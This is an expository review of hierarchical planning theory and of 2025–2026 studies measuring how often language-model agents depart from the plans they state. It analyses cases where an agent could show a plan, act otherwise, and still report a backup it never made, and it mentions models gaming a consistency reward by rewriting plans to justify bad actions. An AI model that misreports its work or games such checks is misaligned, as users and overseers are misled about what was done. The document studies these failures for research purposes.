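Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, study hierarchies with the property that, whenever the problem has a detailed solution, the planner can refine every high-level solution into a detailed one without going back to choose a different high-level plan. A hierarchy has the upward solution property if, for every detailed solution, there is a high-level solution that the planner could have refined into it.

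Either property can fail in the database example. Suppose that only method B is available, and that the high-level description of the backup includes only the copy. "Back up the database, then run the nightly report" then looks like a solution, but the planner cannot refine it into a working plan, so the downward property fails. Running the report before the backup would have worked. Now suppose that both methods are available, but the description wrongly lists stopping the service as an effect of every backup. A planner would reject the backup followed by the report, even though that order works with method A. That detailed solution then has no corresponding high-level solution, so the upward property fails. Angelic semantics avoids both failures when its descriptions are exact, because a high-level plan then counts as a solution exactly when some refinement of it reaches the goal.

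Bacchus and Yang focused mainly on a different kind of hierarchy, named after the ABSTRIPS planner. Its higher levels use the same actions as the detailed level but leave out some preconditions. In one of their examples, a robot has to move to another room through a closed door and leave the door closed. If the high level ignores whether doors are open, the plan is a single action, walking to the other room. Refining it adds actions to open the door beforehand and close it afterwards. The upward property always holds in these hierarchies, because a detailed plan that works will still work when preconditions are removed. The downward property can fail. If the door were locked and the robot had no key, the high-level plan would still be valid at its own level, but it couldn't be refined into a detailed plan that works.

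Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, examine how such failures affect planning efficiency. Earlier analyses had predicted that hierarchies could make planning exponentially faster, but those analyses assumed that every high-level plan was refinable. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and another planner, AbTweak, hierarchies helped only when most high-level plans were refinable, and sometimes made planning slower when most were not.

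Their model represents the search as a tree. Each node is a complete plan at one level of detail, and its B branches are candidate refinements at the next level down. Each plan is refinable with probability p, independently of the others. The model initially assumes that at least one path leads to a complete detailed plan. When the planner reaches a dead end, it goes back up the tree and tries another branch.

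If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack. Search is also fast when p is below 1/B, because bad branches end after a few levels. Between these values, search is slower because many plans can be refined for several levels before they fail. The amount of search then grows by a factor of roughly (pB)ⁿ, where n is the number of levels. If each plan has ten candidate refinements and half of all plans are refinable, each extra level multiplies this factor by about five. The amount of search falls again as p gets close to 1. Bacchus and Yang found the region below 1/B to be of little practical use, since B is usually large and p is rarely that low.

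In the model, every gap in a high-level plan needs about the same number of new actions, and the planner can fill each gap without disturbing the others. If gaps interact, planning effort can grow exponentially with the number of interacting gaps. When p varies between levels, hierarchies usually perform better if refinement is more likely at the lower levels, because the planner then wastes less effort on plans that fail at the last moment.

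For a planner, these failures only waste computing time. The consequences can be worse for an agent that works out the details while it acts, because it may stop the service before discovering that a step has no workable refinement.

Plans with many steps are especially exposed. Suppose a plan has six high-level steps, and the agent can refine each of them with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that it can refine all six is

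0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

With twenty steps, the probability that the whole plan can be refined falls to about 0.12. For a six-step plan to be refinable with probability 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.983. In Bacchus and Yang's model, where B is the number of candidate refinements per plan, a plan-level probability of 0.53 falls between 1/B and 1 whenever B is at least two.

The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration, and real failures are rarely independent. The probability for the whole plan is 0.9 if all six steps always fail together, for example because of a lost network connection, and 0.4 if no two steps ever fail together. Steps can also interfere with each other, as the backup and the report do, so the plan may fail even when each step is refinable by itself.

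### Refinable steps with false descriptions

None of these probabilities measures whether the high-level steps describe their sub-steps accurately. If the only method for "back up the database" were the one that just lists old backups and writes a log entry, the agent could always refine the step, so its refinement probability would be 1, but its description would be false every time. An agent could refine all six steps of a plan even if several of them misdescribed the work.

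A description can also be accurate for a step that the agent cannot carry out. "Copies the database and may stop the service" is a fair summary of methods A and B, but neither method can start if the service has crashed. Olz and colleagues leave a step's guaranteed effects undefined if the step cannot be executed from any state. Otherwise, it would count as guaranteeing every effect, because it has no executable refinement in which an effect could fail to occur.

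Some formal work requires both refinability and truth. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) defines a sound abstraction, a relation between a high-level model and a detailed one. Part of the definition concerns refinability. If the high-level model implies that a sequence of steps is executable and achieves some condition, the detailed model must imply that an executable refinement of the sequence achieves it too. *An Incremental Method for Synthesizing Action Theory Abstractions* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Mancanelli, 2026) gives a test for soundness that also covers truth, since it requires the stated effects of each high-level step to match the result of every way of carrying it out.

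Steps with several methods often fail this test. In the travel-booking example of Banihashemi and colleagues, a customer can pay for a hotel room with or without first applying a reward plan, and the payment adds 100 points to the customer's balance only if the plan has been applied. A single step that allowed both methods could therefore end with different balances. Banihashemi and colleagues propose either splitting the step into several or adding high-level facts that distinguish the outcomes.

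Under this test, "back up the database" could not cover both methods, because they leave the service in different states and the high-level model needs service_running to determine when a backup or report can run. The engineer would have to split it into steps such as "back up while running" and "stop the service and back up". They could still drop copy_offsite from the high-level model, since none of its steps depends on it. The abstraction would be sound, but a company that must keep its data on the premises would not learn from it that backing up while the service is running sends a copy offsite.

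## How often do agents depart from the steps they state?

A sound abstraction describes what will happen if the agent carries out one of the permitted refinements. A language-model agent may do something else, such as list method A's sub-steps for the backup and then switch to method B. In most agents nothing prevents this, because the plan is only text that the model reads before choosing its next action.

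*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 11.5% of the delegation failures that users reported (763 failures) as departures from the expected course of execution, such as a plan the agent had already shown the user. Only 0.5% concern agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. These are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how often agents depart from their plans, and they exclude departures that nobody noticed.

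Oota and colleagues measured departures directly, by comparing the plans that agents declared with the actions they then took.

### Three ways to run the same model

They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home that the agent explores through text commands. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues to fix. Each model worked under three conditions:

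- With no plan, the model runs in a loop known as ReAct. It chooses one action, reads the result and chooses the next.
- With a plan as text (the paper's "Plan+ReAct"), the model first picks a kind of plan and writes one. The same loop then runs with the plan in the model's input.
- With Planning-as-Routing, the model picks a kind of plan, and a fixed program passes the task to an executor designed for that kind.

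The model can pick from four kinds of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, while a sequential plan is a list the agent can revise after each step. A hierarchical plan breaks high-level steps into smaller ones. A search plan is a set of competing plans for the same task.

Oota and colleagues looked for departures in the plan-as-text condition, where the agent has a plan but nothing enforces it. Their rule-based verifier first removes any text that does not call for an action. It then matches each remaining step to an action by intent and target, such as taking a mug, and looks for a set of matches that keeps the declared order. A run preserves its plan only if every scorable step has a match. In one example, the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visits two countertops before it finds the mug, but the additional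 visit does not count as a departure because the verifier allows extra actions.

### Preservation by benchmark and plan length

The table gives the percentage of runs that preserved their plan, as a range across the three models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
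| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, every model departed from its plan in more than half of its runs. Some of the results for long plans are based on very few runs.

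These rates come from the paper's detailed results, which sometimes differ from its prose. The abstract's range of 22–45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench omits Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, the prose gives 65.6–69.1% and an average of 3.3 to 3.8 steps per plan, while the detailed results give 42.2–67.9% and 5.1 to 6.7 steps. WebArena plans were therefore not especially short, so short plans cannot explain why agents kept to them more often there.

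Longer plans are preserved much less often, partly because they have more steps that can fail to find a match. If each step has the same independent probability q of finding a match, a plan with n steps is preserved with probability qⁿ. Qwen preserved 22.3% of its SWE-bench plans with four or five steps, which implies a q of about 0.72. The formula then predicts about 11% for six or seven steps and 5% for eight to ten, and the measured rates were 13.6% and 5.9%. Qwen therefore seems to have followed each step of a long SWE-bench plan about as reliably as each step of a short one.

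In ALFWorld, however, Gemma's rate dropped from 49.6% for plans of four or five steps to 4.8% for plans of six or seven, where the same calculation predicts about 36%. Longer plans may be harder to follow step by step in a home where the agent doesn't know in advance where anything is. Each run also had a limit of 24 actions, so an agent that spent many of them searching could run out before finishing its plan.

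None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones may follow their plans more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested newer models on grid puzzles and found that the executor did not pursue an assigned subgoal in 31.1% of failed runs. The planner and executor disagreed about the state in 85% of failed runs.

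### Hierarchical plans

Agents preserved hierarchical plans, which have high-level steps and sub-steps, less often than any other ordered kind. The rates were 0.8–11.4% on ALFWorld and 14.5–22.6% on Mind2Web. On SWE-bench they were 17.3% for DeepSeek and 14.5% for Qwen. Agents preserved sequential plans much more often on ALFWorld (30.5–49.4%) and Mind2Web (51.0–69.8%), and somewhat more often on SWE-bench (21.4–23.0%). A few of the hierarchical rates are uncertain because they come from few plans. DeepSeek, for example, declared as few as five hierarchical plans per round of ALFWorld.

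Length probably accounts for much of the difference. Gemma's hierarchical plans on ALFWorld averaged ten steps, and its sequential plans averaged about four. Qwen's hierarchical plans on Mind2Web averaged 6.6 steps and survived 17.3% of the time, close to the 17.9% for all its six- and seven-step plans on that benchmark. Many of the same plans are in both groups, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives little evidence that hierarchy itself makes a plan harder to follow.

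A run may preserve its hierarchical plan without achieving the high-level steps, because the verifier checks the order of actions and not their results. One published plan has the high-level step "place in drawer", with sub-steps for going to the drawer, opening it and putting a pepper shaker inside. The agent issued the command "put peppershaker 1 in drawer 1" and then "move peppershaker 1 to drawer 1", probably because the first had no effect. Either command could match the declared step. If the agent had stopped after the first, the run might have counted as preserving the plan even with the pepper shaker still in the agent's hand.

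### Executors that enforce the structure

Planning-as-Routing builds the structure of the plan into the program that runs the agent. For a hierarchical plan, one call to the model splits the task into two to four high-level steps and marks each as either a single action or a step to decompose further. Other calls decompose the steps that need it, down to at most three levels. A worker then receives the steps at the bottom of the tree, called leaves, one at a time and in order. When the worker finishes the leaves under a high-level step, another call writes a one- or two-sentence summary of what that step accomplished.

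Because the program hands out the steps in the declared order, Oota and colleagues treat the order as preserved by construction and do not run the verifier on these runs. That is reasonable, but it establishes only that each instruction reached the worker. In the worker's prompt, the leaf step is "a HINT, not a rigid script", to be ignored if the task needs something else. A worker that received "upload the copy" could instead stop the service and copy the data folder, and the record would still list every step as dispatched in order. The prompt for the summary calls for a factual account, but no separate check compares the summary with the state of the environment. An agent could therefore receive every step in order, produce no backup, and still report that it had backed up the database.

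Oota and colleagues also measured adherence, meaning the share of a plan's executable steps that the agent completed within its budget. For hierarchical plans they counted only leaf steps.

| Benchmark | Leaf steps completed | Tasks with the whole plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 79.3–84.5% | 30.3–41.3% |
| Mind2Web | 31.1–54.2% | 0.2–1.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (two models, one seed) | 16.3–27.1% | 0.2–0.5% |

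An adherence of about 80% on ALFWorld can still leave many high-level steps incomplete, because each one usually depends on several leaves. If an agent completed each leaf with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would complete a high-level step with three leaves only about half the time.

Adherence was 100% for sequential plans on ALFWorld. However, the agent can rewrite the remaining steps as it goes, and the scoring instructions compare its actions with the revised plan, so this score is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan a user saw at the start.

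Low adherence also didn't prevent success. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek completed only 16.3% of its hierarchical leaf steps but fixed 44.2% of the issues, more than any other executor. Many of the planned steps must have been unnecessary, and some may have been impossible. One example plan in the prompts includes running the test suite, which the environment blocks. A user who read the detailed plan as an account of the work would have been wrong about most of it.

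### What the success gains do and don't show

The next table gives success rates in per cent for several of the conditions. "Model's choice" is Planning-as-Routing with the kind of plan the model picked. In the three columns before it, every task went to the same executor.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Hierarchical | Search | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
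| ALFWorld | DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 91.8 | 72.1 |
| | Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| | Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 56.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| | Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 |
| | Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 25.7 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 58.0 | 46.0 |
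| | Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 57.7 | 40.4 |
| | Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| | Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| | Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.3 |

Writing a plan and leaving it in the model's input changed little, and slightly reduced success on Mind2Web. The paper's headline gains, both for DeepSeek, are from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench, using whichever executor turned out best on each benchmark. When DeepSeek chose the executor itself, it reached 72.1% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on SWE-bench.

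Oota and colleagues attribute the gains to executing a plan through a matching structure. Enforcing the order of the steps cannot fully explain them, because the predefined executor also enforces a fixed order and its results are mixed. Compared with a plan as text, the predefined executor helped Gemma greatly on three benchmarks, made little difference to DeepSeek on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, and made DeepSeek ten percentage points worse on WebArena. The hierarchical executor did better than a plan as text in almost every case, but it also made more calls to the model.

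The search executor also has the advantage of trying an average of 3.35 plans per task, each from a fresh start, after which a judge picks the best attempt. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the planless loop three times per task and used the same judge. That raised DeepSeek to 52.6% and Qwen to 66.4% on ALFWorld, still well below search. On SWE-bench, the repeated runs slightly outperformed search for both models.

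When the models chose which kind of plan to use, they did worse than the best single executor in every case except Gemma on WebArena. Oota and colleagues also calculated how each model would have done with its choices shuffled at random among the tasks. Results with the real choices differed from those with the shuffled ones by −2.5 to +0.9 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Showing the models examples of which kind of plan had worked on other tasks helped in most settings, by up to 15.6 points.

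### How reliable is the measure?

Two people independently judged whether 100 ALFWorld runs had preserved their plans. They gave the same answer for 71 of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 55% of runs, so kappa was only 0.35. The verifier's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other.

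Oota and colleagues point out that the verifier disagreed with each person about as much as the two people disagreed with each other. This supports using it in place of a human annotator, but doesn't show that either is accurate. In many runs, it may be unclear whether the agent followed the plan. In one example, the plan is to carry two pillows to a sofa one at a time. The agent tries to pick up both, delivers the first and then returns for the second. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether this follows the plan.

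The rates in the preservation table are therefore rough. Kappa also cannot show whether the verifier finds too many departures or too few. The human check covered only ALFWorld, where commands are short and standardised. Matching may be less reliable on websites and code.

People agree much more when the question is narrower. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent. In most runs the agent was told to follow some version of a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Two annotators and an automated system labelled 320 actions by phase, with a kappa of 0.99. The task was easier partly because the sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run, and partly because the developers had written the plan, with the same phases every time.

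Liu and colleagues then calculated a graded score instead of a pass or fail:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run, and order is the share that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking through the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.91 overall. An all-or-nothing verifier would fail the same run. An agent that skips both reproduction and validation still scores 0.63, although it never tested its patch. The same set of runs could therefore look mostly compliant or mostly non-compliant, depending on how they are scored.

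Some departures are useful. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easier problems and follow the plan more closely on harder ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. That conclusion is sound for task performance, but a departure still misinforms a user who relies on the displayed plan, whether or not it helps complete the task.

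A plan that looks good is not much more likely to succeed, at least on ALFWorld. Oota and colleagues had a language model score each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing its execution. The correlation between score and task success was never stronger than 0.181, so the scores accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91%.

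The scoring may be part of the reason. Nearly all the averages were between 2.4 and 2.9, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Plan quality is also hard to score consistently. The scoring method comes from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used a different model as the judge. Of that paper's six judges, the one for plan quality was the least consistent from run to run. Its scores had a correlation of 0.672 with human scores, compared with 0.917 for the plan adherence judge, so a model may be much better at recognising whether an agent followed a plan than whether the plan was good.

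### A stated decision in poker

A poor measure can also create most of an apparent mismatch. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision each model stated with the action it took. The models reasoned in ordinary language, wrote their decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a separate line in a fixed format, and then gave the action in a form the simulator could read.

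Wang first tried to extract the decision from the reasoning with a program that searched for phrases such as "should raise" and kept the last match. By this measure, the action contradicted the decision in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang read the decision from the fixed line instead, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

The phrase search failed because models often mention options in their reasoning that they then reject. An agent might write "I should export the database, although if the service were down I should copy the folder", and the program would record a decision to copy the folder. The search also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. A third model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, had a mismatch rate of 1.4% when measured with the fixed line, but only 62% of its responses included that line.

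Wang locates the remaining gap earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. Wang asked models to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule for choosing an action, and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly but decided to call, explaining that the hand had only marginal strength.

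Haiku's decision differed from a computed reference action in 731 of 1,928 cases, and Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 37.8% of the classified errors, the estimated chance of winning was far off, and another 28.8% were borderline cases. In the remaining 33.4%, the decision contradicted the rule that Haiku had just stated, and 99.5% of these contradictions were in the cautious direction. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, such contradictions made up only 8.4% of the classified errors.

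Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced contradictions from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, so the model could often apply the rule but other considerations overrode it. The count could miss contradictions that happened to produce the reference action, because the reference action determines which decisions count as errors. Wang describes the test as independent of the reference action because it compares a model's own rule with its own decision, but that independence applies only to each comparison.

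### Why a decision is easier to keep than a plan

Agents departed from their stated decision about 1% of the time in poker and from their declared plan more than 70% of the time on ALFWorld. These figures are compatible because a stated decision and a declared plan are very different commitments.

In poker, the model states its decision and its action in the same response, a few words apart, and learns nothing new in between. An agent doing a household task makes many observations while carrying out its plan. If it planned to take the tomato from the fridge and the fridge is empty, it has a good reason to do something else.

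A plan also gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent departed from each step 1.8% of the time, it would complete a six-step plan as stated about 90% of the time, since 0.982⁶ ≈ 0.90. For that rate to fall to 25%, which is typical of ALFWorld, the agent would have to depart from about 21% of steps. The number of steps therefore explains only a small part of the difference.

Some of the remaining gap may be measurement error. A poker decision is one of four words, which also name the actions. Plan steps are written in free English, so Oota and colleagues' verifier has to match each step to an action, much as Wang's phrase search had to identify the decision. If the verifier missed one genuine match in five, it would count only 26% of six-step plans as fully followed, even if the agent had followed all of them. Nobody has measured its error rate per step, and it may also count steps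 as followed when they weren't, because it accepts commands that had no effect. Wang's result is a reason to doubt the exact size of the gap in plans, but it isn't evidence that the gap would shrink to 1%.

The remaining gap in poker is closer to a failure of refinement consistency than to a departure from a plan. Haiku stated a rule, made a decision that did not follow from it, and then carried out that decision. Comparing stated sub-steps with actions would also miss the problem in a backup step whose sub-steps only list old backups, as long as the agent executed those sub-steps in order.

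## Why do stated subgoals and executed actions come apart?

Suppose an agent's next sub-step is "export the database", but it stops the database service instead. The executor may have misread a status page and concluded that the service was already down. It may have selected the export but issued the wrong command. Or it may have had the information it needed to choose the export and still chosen something else. The action log could be identical in these three cases, so finding the cause takes an experiment that controls the inputs or outputs of each part of the agent. Alternatively, the agent may have made no error and changed its plan because it had just learned that the export could not work.

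### Planner and executor can read the same screen differently

Li and colleagues checked whether the planner and executor disagreed about the facts in Sokoban, a grid puzzle where a player pushes boxes onto targets, and MiniGrid, where an agent has tasks such as finding keys and opening doors. The planner and executor each fill in a short form describing the current screen, without seeing the other's form. The Sokoban form covers the number of boxes and targets, the number of boxes already on targets, and what is in each of the four cells around the player. A program compares the two forms and records a mismatch if any entry differs.

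In one Sokoban run, the planner correctly identified a box directly above the player. Its plan was to move left and then up, so that the player would stand beside the box. The executor incorrectly identified the square above the player as empty floor, moved up first, and pushed the box against a wall.

Mismatches were more common when the executor was much weaker than the planner. The table gives percentages for some of the 16 model pairs.

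| Planner | Executor | Input | Handoffs with a mismatch | Executor's form fully correct | Subgoals pursued | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-5 | Opus-5 | screenshots | 26.5 | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.3 |
| Opus-5 | Sonnet-5 | screenshots | 64.0 | 37.5 | 94.7 | 33.2 |
| Opus-5 | Sonnet-5 | text | 11.6 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-sol | screenshots | 41.6 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 71.8 |
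| GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-sol | text | 2.5 | 98.5 | 59.3 | 85.7 |

An executor can try to follow a plan and still take actions that don't match it. When Sonnet-5 replaced Opus-5 as the executor, it pursued its subgoals almost as often, but the mismatch rate more than doubled and success fell from 86.3% to 33.2%.

The Opus-5 planner's form was fully correct at 87.6% of handoffs, and the Sonnet-5 executor's at 37.5%. The planner must therefore have been right and the executor wrong in at least about 50% of handoffs, which accounts for most of the 64% mismatch rate. Much of the mismatch came from misreading the screenshots. When both models received a text description of the grid instead, the mismatch rate fell to 11.6% and success rose to 72.1%.

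Some disagreement is also noise, since a model may give two different answers about the same screen. To check this, Li and colleagues collected eight answers per role for each of 300 observations. With screenshots, two Opus-5 answers differed about 27% of the time when they came from the same role and 50% of the time when they came from different roles. For GPT-5.6-sol the figures were 38% and 46%, so most of its disagreement between roles would also have appeared between two answers from the same role.

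### Does the disagreement cause the failures?

The share of failed runs with at least one mismatch, 85%, cannot show cause by itself, and Li and colleagues give no matching figure for successful runs. That figure is probably high too. With Opus-5 in both roles, 26.5% of handoffs had a mismatch, yet most runs succeeded. If mismatches were independent, a run with six handoffs would contain at least one with probability

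1 − (1 − 0.265)⁶ ≈ 0.84

Real mismatches probably cluster on difficult screens, which would lower the figure. Still, a single mismatch in a long run is weak evidence about why the run failed. Failed runs may also last longer, which gives them more chances to contain a mismatch.

Of the runs in which the executor pursued every subgoal, 82.9% contained a mismatch. This doesn't settle why stated subgoals and executed actions differ, because an executor can pursue every subgoal and still fail the task. About 28% of all runs across the 16 pairs succeeded.

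Experiments that change what the executor knows provide better evidence. Li and colleagues took 300 Sokoban positions, kept the subgoal and the executor the same, and added relevant facts that Opus-5 had read from the screen. When the subgoal was achievable, GPT-5.6-sol's first move made progress towards it in 94.5% of cases, up from 69.9%. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate rose from 32.2% to 80.9%. When random values replaced the added facts, the rates were only 77.5% and 29.2%. A wrong picture of the environment therefore makes executors miss subgoals they could have achieved. But the added facts make the executor's picture more accurate as well as closer to the planner's, so the experiment doesn't show that agreement alone helps.

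Li and colleagues also supplied the true state throughout complete runs, with GPT-5.6-sol as planner and the weaker GPT-5.6-terra as executor. They report that success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. The size of this gain is doubtful because they describe the experiment as using only Sokoban, but the 47.2% baseline equals the pair's figure for Sokoban and MiniGrid combined. In the paper's main results, the same pair solved Sokoban in 75.1% of runs.

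The proposed remedy, ConPAct, needs no access to the true state. When the two forms conflict, a program pauses the game, shows both roles the conflicting entries without indicating which is right, and allows up to three rounds of discussion. With the same pair of models, this raised MiniGrid success from 38.6% to 54.4%. Nearly half of the gain may come from thinking again, since a general request to review, with no mention of the conflicting entries, raised success to 45.7%. GPT-5.6-sol alone reached 54.5%, so ConPAct made up for the loss from giving the moves to a weaker model but did no better than removing that model. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, ConPAct added only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points to the success rate.

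The two roles can also settle on the same mistake, and comparing their forms cannot detect this.

### A correct plan followed by the wrong action

A model can also contradict itself within a single response, so mismatched pictures cannot explain every departure from a stated subgoal. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "execution gap" in agents that operate phones and computers. In one example, the agent's reasoning states that it will tap a visible "+" button, but the agent then issues a command to launch the app.

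Ordinary reinforcement learning can penalise the correct half of such a response. During training, the model writes several responses to the same screen, and each earns a reward for its action. The training program then calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A negative advantage makes every part of the response less likely in future, including a correct plan that came before a wrong action.

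PACT uses an annotated correct action for each training screen. A rule-based program picks out responses in which the stated plan matches the annotated action but the agent's own action is wrong and doesn't match the plan. PACT then makes two changes:

- It protects the plan by setting any negative advantage on the plan's words to zero. If the response has an advantage of −1.2, the plan's words get 0 and the action still gets −1.2.
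- It repairs the action by keeping the reasoning as written, placing the annotated action after it, and training the model to prefer this action to the one it produced.

To test whether the repair works, Cai and colleagues held the plan fixed. They found 23 screens where an ordinarily trained model had stated a valid next step but then wrongly launched an app. For each screen, they gave that model and the PACT model the same instruction and the ordinary model's exact reasoning up to the point where the action begins. The ordinary model now produced the correct action on 13 of the 23 screens, and the PACT model did so on all 23.

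The test isolates the last stage well, because every model started from the same correct plan. But the gain comes from the repair rather than the plan protection, since a version without that protection also scored 23. The sample is small and covers one type of mistake. Cai and colleagues also chose the screens because the ordinary model had failed on all of them, yet it scored 13 in this test. The paper doesn't explain the change, even though the models were set to generate text deterministically. Many of the original errors may have depended on small details of the set-up.

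The improvement was smaller across whole tasks. PACT completed 80 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, compared with 70 for ordinary training. A version trained for desktops completed 163 of 369 OSWorld tasks, compared with 151. Differences this small could partly be due to chance.

### Agreement can be high when both are wrong

One might try to close the gap by rewarding a model whenever its action matches its plan. Cai and colleagues avoid this, because a model can earn the reward by changing its plan to justify a bad action. Suppose the task is to make a new backup without interrupting the service:

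| Stated plan | Executed action | Plan right? | Action right? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export the database | exports it | yes | yes | yes |
| Export the database | stops the service | yes | no | no |
| List last week's backups | exports the database | no | yes | no |
| List last week's backups | lists them | no | no | yes |

A consistency score depends only on the last column, so the first and last rows get the same score. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), an earlier study of phone agents, therefore scores the reasoning and the action separately against the correct action.

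In a case from Cai and colleagues, an agent was asked to turn on location access, which was already on. The agent misread the switch as off, planned to tap it, and then tapped it, which was the wrong action even though it matched the plan.

When given only the overall goal, the PACT model produced an action that matched its plan on 7,046 of the 8,444 screens in AndroidControl, a phone benchmark. Its action matched the annotated one on only about 5,350 screens, so on at least roughly 1,700 screens the action matched the plan but not the annotation. Some of these actions may have been valid alternatives, because the benchmark records only one correct action per screen.

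Plan protection seems to help. Cai and colleagues compared PACT with a version without plan protection on 30 screens where the ordinary model had shown an execution gap. Both models acted in line with their own plans on 24 of these screens. Of those 24, PACT's plan was correct on 18 and the other version's on 13.

### The information is available but does not decide the action

A model may also have the relevant facts and still choose badly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It receives the whole map as text on every turn, so missing information cannot explain a bad move.

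They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the agent's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from the model's internal activity. They treated the result as an estimate of the model's belief. They then inferred from the model's moves how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap compares two expected values under the estimated belief:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

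Suppose the belief gives an 80% chance of being in a cell where moving up is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0, and a 20% chance of being in a cell where the values are reversed. Moving up then has an expected value of 0.8 and moving right 0.2, so if the agent moves right, the gap is 0.6.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. Yet the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning. For states absent from their training data, they identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the model's beliefs without improving its estimate of the state.

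This conclusion is less secure than it appears from the numbers, because the gap can shrink when the belief becomes less certain, even if behaviour stays the same. If the belief in the example changed from 80/20 to 60/40, moving right would leave a gap of only 0.2. The inferred values are also only a rough guide to behaviour, correctly predicting 29.2% of new moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

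Three decisions are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, but when asked separately about the same map, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. These are only illustrations, and Okcu and colleagues caution that a separate question may bring out information the model didn't use when it chose its move.

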